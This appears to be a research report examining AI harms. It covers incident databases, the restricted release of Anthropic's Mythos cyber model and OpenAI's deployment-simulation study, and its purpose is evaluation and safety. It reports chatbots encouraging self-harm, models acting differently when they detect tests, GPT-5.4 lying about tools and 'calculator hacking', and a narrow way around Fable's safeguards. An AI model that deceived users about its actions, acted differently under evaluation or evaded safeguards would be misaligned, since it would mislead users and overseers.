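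Of the incidents classified, 779 (59%) were attributed to how organisations deployed or governed a system, 297 (22%) to misuse, 196 (15%) to a failure of the model and 59 (4%) to poor handling of data. In one deployment failure, Snap added a chatbot to an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The model failures included a school's weapons detector that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed a student.

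Jiao and colleagues reasonably conclude that testing models is not enough to anticipate the harms most often reported for children. This does not mean that distribution matters more than capability, since the deployment group includes problems that have little to do with access, such as breaking regulations.

The study also classifies an incident as a model failure only when the model malfunctions, so a harmful new ability that works as intended never counts as one. When pupils in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make nude pictures of their classmates, the researchers recorded malicious use because the app did what its makers intended.

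The researchers agreed only moderately on causes, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80. The researchers disagreed most about labels within the same broad group, such as malicious and improper use, so the totals for the four groups are probably more reliable than those for the finer categories.

The share of misuse also depends on the sample and the definitions. In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) classified 61% of 133 entries in the AI Incident Database from May to November 2025 as misuse. The entries covered people of all ages.

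### Which problems companies ask outsiders to report

Incident data can also help show whether companies look for the problems that reach the news. Many software companies invite outsiders to report security flaws, sometimes for a reward. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compares the reporting policies of 264 AI companies with about 320 entries in the AI Incident Database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems.

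The policies that mentioned AI were mostly about technical attacks, such as stealing a model or reaching another customer's data. Eleven mentioned jailbreaking (getting a model to drop its safeguards), and eight of those excluded it. Google's reason, which became the study's title, was that abuse risks are often inherent to product features.

This mismatch is only weak evidence of neglect. Reward programmes are for flaws that engineers can fix, and a company may deal with toxic content through red-teaming or monitoring, neither of which Piao and colleagues examined. Most of the other 95% of companies had not rejected reports about content, since 36% of the whole sample had no reporting channel and many others did not mention AI. But if Google is right that abuse is often inherent in the product, fixing individual flaws will not remove it, and it will probably grow with the number of users.

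### Harms that never reach a database

A harm has to pass six stages to become a database entry. Someone must notice it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell somebody who will report it. The people who run the database must then find the report and accept it. If half of the harms that reached each stage passed it, only one in 64 would enter the database (0.5^6).

Incident databases are much more likely to record some harms than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect good coverage of sudden, dramatic events that affect vocal English speakers, such as a shocking reply from a chatbot, but poor coverage of slow harms, such as a credit-scoring system that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. Jiao and colleagues likewise warn that sexualised images are prominent in their data partly because a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces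 a single event to report.

Incident databases also miss misuse that succeeds without being detected. The victim of a fraudulent email may never learn that AI wrote it, and nobody reports spying they haven't noticed. The most skilled attackers are presumably the best at staying hidden, so the finding that most reported misuse is simple may partly reflect who gets caught. AI companies' threat reports fill only part of this gap.

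Entries also cover events of very different sizes. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database had one entry for a faked video of a Slovenian surgeon promoting a supposed parasite remedy, and one for a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. The estimated three million sexualised images generated by Grok could be counted as one incident or as millions.

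A database can also contain more entries than there were incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that, according to the AI Incident Database, reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were already more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. The rise could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that journalists and editors recorded a larger share of incidents.

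Editors' work can noticeably affect how many incidents a database adds. According to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*, the database added 108 incident numbers in the three months to January 2026 and 148 between May and July. Atherton explains that some of the later batch came from working through older news, including a large set of reports from Kosovo. The OECD notes that AI incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

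The invented figures below show how three different changes could produce the same count.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2, wider access | Year 2, riskier model | Year 2, more press coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 5 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Harms per 100,000 users | 20 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harms | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share that reaches the database | 5% | 5% | 5% | 25% |
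| **Database entries** | **10** | **50** | **50** | **50** |

With wider access, the risk per user stays at 20 in 100,000, but harms increase fivefold because there are five times as many users. With more press coverage, the number of harms does not change. Someone who saw only the last row could not tell which of these had happened.

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the causes. An analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods, using official records where possible and combining partial sources where necessary. The two estimates are related as follows:

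**growth in harm = growth in exposure × growth in harm per exposure**

For self-driving vehicles in the United States, the harm was crashes that caused injury or property damage, and exposure was miles driven. Recorded crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes grew by a factor of 1.9 and mileage by a factor of 3.3, so crashes per mile fell by about 42%.

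The researchers found a similar pattern in Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that these conversations tripled, from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to about a third. These figures are rough because the researchers took OpenAI's statistics for ChatGPT and assumed that other companies' chatbots performed similarly.

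In both examples, total harm grew because use grew, even though each use became safer. This is fairly good evidence that distribution can determine how much harm a technology does. But neither example involves misuse, and the method does not explain why use increased. As with agents, better technology may have attracted more users.

### The test on AI-assisted cyberattacks

Mengesha and colleagues also tried their method on deliberate harm. They asked how many financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees suffered data breaches from AI-assisted attacks in the year to October 2024 and in the year to October 2025. The AI Incident Database had one matching entry for the first year and two for the second. The OECD's monitor had three and four.

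In annual reports on data breaches from the telecoms company Verizon, recorded breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50, but breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon did not know the victim's size for most of the sector's breaches, and the organisations that supply its data change from year to year. None of the sources examined separated attacks that used AI from those that did not.

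Exposure was even harder to estimate, because it meant the number of attempted attacks, including those that failed or that nobody noticed. The researchers could not classify the trend. They thought that AI-assisted attacks and cyberattacks in general had both probably increased, but they could not tell whether each attack had become more likely to succeed. Their test on investment scams that use deepfakes was also inconclusive.

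Verizon's 2026 report contains some evidence about capability. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it includes data on 793 attackers who broke Anthropic's rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques. Verizon judged that AI mainly automated well-documented methods and let attackers use them on a larger scale. This fits the idea that existing abilities are reaching more people, but Anthropic's data cover only the attackers it caught.

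### No standard record of how people got access

Neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD's database has a standard field that shows whether someone used an API, open weights, an app or an agent. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists the AI Incident Database's core fields, which include the date, the organisation that allegedly deployed the system, the people harmed and the system involved. Optional labels include the type of harm and the attacker's intent, but most entries lack them. The OECD's labels include the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the system's task. Jiao and colleagues added their own labels for causes and harms, but none for how people accessed the system.

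The name of a system does not show how someone got access to it. A person who used Stable Diffusion may have downloaded the weights or visited a website that ran the model for them. Often nobody knows which system was involved, and the AI Incident Database groups such cases under "unknown generative AI tools". One of them is a deepfake video in which Guernsey's chief minister appeared to endorse an investment scheme.

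Researchers could add some of this information later. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to label the AI Incident Database's reports under five classification schemes, and a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers. A similar system could cheaply label the route of access, but only where the original report mentioned it.

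### What a fair test would need

To compare distribution with capability fairly, researchers would need a measure of harm that does not depend on news coverage, such as a regular survey of fraud victims, and a way to weight cases by severity. They would also need the number of users for each route of access and test results for the exact model those people used. Companies hold much of this information but publish little of it. Laws in the European Union and California provide for companies to report some serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that these laws do not require anyone to publish the reports.

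Access and capability would also have to change at different times. If a company offered the same model in some countries before others, researchers could compare harm in the two groups, much as Adena and colleagues compared German districts that had good radio reception with districts that had bad reception. To study capability, they could look at what happened when a company introduced a better model but kept the interface and price the same.

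Even then, it might be impossible to divide the harm neatly between wider access and a better model. Suppose an old model causes 10 harms a year with few users and 60 with many, while a new model causes 20 with few users and 200 with many. Wider access multiplies the old model's harm by six, and the better model doubles the harm among few users. If the two effects were independent, the new model with many users would cause 120 harms (10 × 6 × 2). The other 80 can't be assigned to either cause alone because they come from the combination, perhaps because the new model lets unskilled people succeed.

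Researchers would also have to compare each incident with the developer's pre-release assessment, because the claim is about uses the assessors did not foresee. Neither database has a standard field for whether the developer foresaw the use. If an assessment led a company to block a harmful use, there may be no incident to record, so incident databases will tend to make assessments look worse than they are.

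Even with excellent data, the risk of rare catastrophes would be hard to estimate. If an AI-assisted attack on a catastrophic scale had a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in three years would be 86% (0.95^3). Three years without such an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the most capable models are safe to release.

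## What developers and regulators check in 2026, and the case of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public after testing it and judging it too dangerous to release. The general-purpose language model had turned out to be exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The case helps show whether testing before release can work, because incident databases rarely record harms that an assessment prevented.

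### What the tests found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes cyber tests that range from puzzles to simulated break-ins. Cybench, the simplest, consists of problems from hacking competitions. Mythos solved each of the 35 problems Anthropic used on all ten attempts, so the test can no longer measure progress. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which a model gets a rough description of a known flaw in real open-source software and has to reproduce it. Mythos succeeded on 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

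An attacker also needs an exploit, a way to use the flaw to take control. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, but it produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then tested Mythos on 50 groups of crashes that Opus had discovered. Mythos had five attempts at each to run its own code and copy a secret, and it could do so reliably. Nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, so Anthropic removed them and repeated the test, and Mythos still beat the older models. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so a success did not amount to taking over a real user's computer.

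In a test run by outside testers, Mythos completed a simulated attack on a company network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. No other leading model had finished it. However, these simulations lacked many of the defences of real networks. Mythos also failed a simulated attack on industrial systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computer for testing).

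The most persuasive results came from software already in use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without catching it.

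### Fewer users and looser filters

Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and it wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them with such models.

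Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse. The activities it watched for ranged from building computer worms, which is almost never innocent, to looking for flaws, which usually is. It let these requests through because defenders need to do much of what attackers do. Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy includes a similar plan from October 2024 to loosen safeguards for some partners and rely on vetting them as a "compensating control" (Anthropic, 2026).

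Anthropic sharply reduced one term in the formula for expected harm, the number of people with access, and lowered another by choosing partners who were unlikely to attempt an attack. In exchange, it accepted weaker protection against any partner who did.

Mythos is the clearest counterexample so far to the claim that surprising uses come from old abilities reaching new people. A competent person could rarely get a working Firefox exploit from Opus 4.6 but usually could from Mythos. The developer found this new ability in testing before release and responded by limiting distribution. An assessor who had asked only how many people would use Mythos, and through what interface, would have missed the danger.

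Even here, part of the danger was that a rare skill would spread. The best human researchers could already find and exploit flaws like these, but Anthropic worried that doing so now took far less money and expertise.

The decision also went beyond what Anthropic's main safety policy required. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic says in a footnote to the *System Card* that the policy was not the reason for the restriction. The testing was useful because the company chose to act on it. xAI, by contrast, launched Grok's edit button despite earlier press reports of misuse.

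### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

By 22 May the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software, according to a second Anthropic report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The table shows how many flaws Anthropic had reported to the maintainers of such projects. Openwall (2026) copied the May figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, and the November figures come directly from Anthropic (2026).

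| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws fixed doubled, but the number still waiting for a fix tripled. The dashboard lists a flaw as fixed once the maintainers release a fix, but many users may not have installed it.

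In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had explained that many reports were recent, that some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and that the people who do this work were already overloaded. The first explanation has become weaker with time. About 60% of the flaws reported by 22 May would still have been open in November, even if all 629 fixes were for flaws in that group. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

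Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. External security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. The security company VulnCheck describes five findings sent to one maintainer. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

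Organisations with staff to repair their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos. Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually go through volunteers. So the benefits of Mythos depended heavily on whether the recipients of its findings had time to act on them, which no test of the model could have measured.

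### From 50 organisations to the public

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get access, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a public release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

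One week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Governments, private companies and Anthropic's teams had spent thousands of hours over several weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards, so testing must have been well under way when Anthropic said that adequate safeguards did not exist. Outsiders can't tell whether the last improvements came that week or the company changed its mind about what was adequate.

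Anthropic also lowered the price, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $10 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In nine weeks, this class of model went from being available to about 50 organisations to being a commercial product that, by Anthropic's account, reached hundreds of millions of people.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic turned the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received no specific explanation but understood that officials knew of a way around Fable's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, this had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and other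 public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

Anthropic distinguished this narrow method from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities and which no tester had found. It argued that perfect resistance is probably impossible today, so developers should make successful attacks narrow or expensive and watch closely for them. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and the government has not published its evidence. Access returned after a little over two weeks, in what *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls a fragile truce. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

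The harm prevented by the restricted release is difficult to estimate. Anthropic later reported finding no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, but nobody can observe what would have happened if it had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If the sceptics are right, defenders had only a short head start, though Mozilla and others used it to repair hundreds of flaws.

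By October, Anthropic was sorting security professionals into three tiers of access and blocking fewer of their requests. Every tier included Anthropic's most capable models. The company had moved from choosing partners one at a time towards a system that many more defenders could apply to join.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Safeguards for a public model are difficult because harmful and harmless requests can look identical. For example, a programmer who wants to repair their own software and a thief who has copied someone else's may use exactly the same words to ask the model to fix flaws in the code.

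The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their example is a model asked to write a persuasive email to a customer. The request doesn't show whether the sender is a business or a fraudster, because the harmful part may be a link or attachment added later. Better training can't fully solve this problem. Refusing every such request would fail honest users, but accepting them will sometimes help criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in email filters and web browsers.

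This fits the earlier cases. OpenAI could not recognise a propagandist's short comment from its text alone, and the group that used Claude for espionage split its attack into small tasks that looked legitimate. Glasswing followed the same principle, with Anthropic vetting the organisations instead of relying on Mythos to screen each request.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied that safety is sometimes a property of a model. If the same anonymous public can use two models through the same website, and only one can write a working browser exploit, the models differ in safety even though the context is the same. A model that cannot help with a particular attack is safe in that respect whoever uses it, at least until someone retrains it or gives it better tools. A model should also refuse some requests, such as one for a sexual image of a child, no matter who is asking.

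Each argument is right about a different kind of misuse. O'Keefe's is strongest for rare abilities with catastrophic uses, because a test can show whether a model has the ability, and the developer may be able to remove it or keep it from the public. Ordinary abilities such as writing, programming and editing photos fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better, because they are useful mainly for working in so many contexts. Cyber skills fall in between. Mythos was more dangerous than Opus 4.6, but whether a particular request was dangerous depended on who owned the code.

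### What the companies' frameworks cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that names the capabilities the company considers most dangerous and explains what it will do if a model reaches them. The table uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* from July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI has since been rewriting its framework.

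| Company | Harms with capability thresholds | What calls for a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Public release of a significantly more capable model, and some models used only inside the company |
| OpenAI | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | New frontier models, much more capable agents, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model |
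| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research | New frontier models, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities |

Anthropic assesses cyberattacks under a separate document, its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which it says also covers weapons of mass destruction, sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California law requires the company to publish such a framework, and Anthropic uses it to sort models into tiers by capability.

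None of the three lists has a threshold for fraud or sexual images of real people. Companies address these harms through usage rules and ordinary safety tests, which can be strict, but they do not trigger the formal process that can hold back a frontier model. Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation comes closest to covering an everyday harm, though it too concerns effects on a severe scale.

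OpenAI's rule on existing models is the most relevant to distribution. Its examples of changes that could make an earlier assessment out of date include enabling fine-tuning (further training by customers), publishing the weights and adding significant new features. An unchanged model can therefore need a new assessment. But the rule applies only to the harms in the framework. If xAI had followed the same rule, Grok's edit button might have counted as a significant change, but an assessor could have approved it after checking that it gave no new help with weapons or hacking.

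Anthropic's trigger for a public release depends on capability, so a new app or a large customer would not meet it unless the model was also significantly more capable than those already analysed. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer does review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. That review is a sensible place to ask about distribution, but the policy doesn't cover fake images, so a partnership could be consistent with it and still lead to large numbers of them.

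One threshold in Anthropic's policy does depend partly on how people use a system. It covers AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets. But Anthropic wrote it to address sabotage by the AI itself, so it does not cover a criminal who tricks someone's OpenClaw agent into handing over passwords.

Anthropic has also weakened the link between its thresholds and its decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That may be true,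 but the company's leaders now have more discretion over how to respond to a worrying test result.

The policy deals better with many releases that each add a little risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already as dangerous, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

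### What red-teamers try

Most of the expert testing reported for Mythos was about the worst things the model could help with. Specialists in biology and chemistry tried to get useful help with weapons and compared the model with human experts. In one trial, people with biology doctorates tried to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help, and every plan had critical shortcomings. Other testers gave Mythos networks to break into and sandboxes to escape from. Fable's testers mainly tried to find a universal jailbreak.

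Some of this testing takes distribution into account. Anthropic assessed a wider release of Mythos than the one it planned, and concluded that the risk from novel biological weapons would remain low even if the model were released to the public. It also compared the model with the tools available in 2023, a fixed baseline that avoids the problem of judging each model against recent competitors.

But red-teamers, like the recruits in an uplift trial, can't show how many members of the public would attempt an attack without being asked. In the *System Card*, Anthropic described its tests of everyday conversations, including those on suicide and political bias, as less relevant because so few people would use Mythos Preview. That was sensible for a release to a small group of security teams, but it means that an assessment made for a restricted release can't simply be reused for a public one.

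### What the rules add

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model using other criteria, including some that concern distribution, such as the tools the model can use and its number of registered users. The law presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

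The law therefore treats wide use as a possible source of danger in itself. Reach helps determine which developers have the extra duties, but developers can't learn from it what a new audience will do. The threshold of 10,000 businesses would also suit a model inside office software better than one used by millions of individuals on a social network, where the number of end users is the more useful measure.

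The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. The possible sources of risk listed in the code include release and distribution strategies, access to tools, human oversight and the number of users. The code calls for an updated report on a model if changes in the model's use or its integration into other systems mean that the earlier safety argument no longer holds.

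This comes closer to this report's definition of distribution than any of the three company frameworks. A developer following the code would have good reason to reassess an old model when a popular agent or a social network adopts it. But the developer still has to find out about the change and decide that it is material. The Digital Services Act had the same weakness, since X judged for itself whether to include Grok.

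In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft, from January 2025, advises developers to describe likely attackers, estimate how much a model would add to what those attackers can already do, and make sure they can manage the risk before releasing the model. It treats the form of release as part of that decision, because publishing weights is irreversible, and it also covers monitoring after release. The draft connects capability and distribution well, but developers don't have to follow it.

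### Which parts of distribution current practice covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict what it will do in real use. One reason is that models increasingly behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Another is that tests are simpler than the conditions in which people use the models.

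The Mythos tests overstated the model's ability in some ways and understated it in others. The simulated networks lacked real defences, so attacks were often easier than they would be in practice. But the model kept improving as testers let it work for longer, so stopping it at a fixed limit understated its ability. Anthropic admitted that it found mistakes late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model. It also admitted that its judgements relied increasingly on opinion because many of the tests had become too easy for Mythos.

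Longer and more realistic tests would narrow this part of the gap. They would do less to reduce uncertainty about who will use the model and for what. OpenAI has begun to test new models on past conversations, which helps predict what its existing users will use them for.

Developers handle supervision better than the other factors that make up distribution. They decide whether to publish weights, whom to vet and what to monitor, and Glasswing shows that they can use these controls well. They also pay some attention to users' skill and tools. Threat models often describe a novice or an expert, and developers now test many models as agents that can use tools.

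They handle the number of users less well, because an increase rarely leads to a new assessment of a model that passed. Price and convenience get even less attention. The Mythos documents do not estimate how many more people would attempt an attack at $10 per million tokens than at $25, though such a price cut could matter a good deal for ordinary crime.

The biggest omission is changes made by people other than the developer. Most current assessments begin when a developer has a new model, so they can easily miss someone else finding a new way to distribute an old one. A 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center examines mistakes by distributors and governments as well as developers, which is the right scope given what happened on X, ClawHub and Civitai.

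## OpenAI's deployment simulation, a way to predict behaviour before release

Most tests before release use prompts that someone wrote, or picked because they were difficult. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a different method they developed at OpenAI. They replay ordinary ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model, predict how often it will misbehave after release, and then check the prediction. Their results give some idea of how much a developer can foresee from how its existing users behave.

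### How the simulation works

The team starts with a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. If someone asked GPT-5.2 to check a fact, for example, the team keeps the question, discards GPT-5.2's answer and gets one from GPT-5.4.

An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list. Once the list is final, another language model grades each reply against it, following fixed instructions. If the grader marks 20 of 100,000 replies as harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

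Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered replies that OpenAI prohibits, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly covered dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

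Replaying real conversations also makes models less likely to behave differently because they have detected a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost all traditional tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI usually compares models using difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The simulation and the difficult prompts both covered nine categories of prohibited content. Across the three model changes, the real rate in a category rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation gave the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%).

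Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism. None of the four models had given a bad reply to the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not indicate a direction. Without extremism, the simulation would score nine out of ten and the prompts seven, a much smaller lead.

Predicting the exact rate is harder. The median error was a factor of 1.5, but some forecasts were off by much more, as the table shows for GPT-5.4.

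| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool to do sums while pretending to search for information. The forecast for it was 21 times too low. A forecast that assumed GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have been only about three times too low.

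The simulation came closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time). It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less.

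Looking only at the categories that changed slightly biases the comparison against the simpler forecast of no change, which is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of them. A developer also can't know in advance which categories will change. But a forecast of no change can't warn of a new problem, and the simulation did predict that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often.

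The team registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table on 20 April 2026, after the model's release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. It had registered an earlier set on 6 March, then improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out. The March forecasts did not significantly outperform either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change. After seeing the results, the team corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made its own method look worse.

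The automated audit, run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have revealed calculator hacking before that model's release. The researchers knew of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period, so this one success is little evidence of how reliably the audit would find others.

### Why changes in users' requests mattered less

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation poorly imitates the conditions in which the model will be used. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This used requests people had made to GPT-5.4, so any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the imitation. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies to these requests with its replies to the older requests people had sent GPT-5.2. The simulation was equally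 imperfect in both cases, so the difference reflected what people had asked.

Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation imitated real deployment poorly. With perfect imitation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. Tools are a longer-lasting problem, because a web page may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model edit real files or send real messages could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

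One solution is to use another model to simulate the tools. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

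These results count against the claim that distribution matters more than capability, at least within an existing product. Requests from conversations with GPT-5.2 were enough to predict nearly all of the rise in lying about tools in GPT-5.4, which suggests that the model itself caused most of it. If surprises in ChatGPT came mainly from new people or new requests, those older conversations would have predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour poorly.

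However, rates of misbehaviour also varied from week to week while the model stayed the same, and in the typical category this variation was greater than the change from one model to the next. The largest changes tended to come with new models. OpenAI also adjusted ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, so changes in what users wanted cannot explain all of the weekly variation.

WildChat is a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing what they wrote. Forecasts based on these older chats from a different group of users were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. For ordinary chat, a sample that was two or three years out of date was therefore still fairly informative.

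### New products and new kinds of use

The main study could not test what happens when a model reaches people through a new product. It covered only ChatGPT and excluded the API, the coding agent Codex and the Enterprise version. If OpenAI had applied the same exclusions in 2020, it would have missed AI Dungeon, which used GPT-3 through the API. The study would also miss agents that other people build on OpenAI's models, such as OpenClaw.

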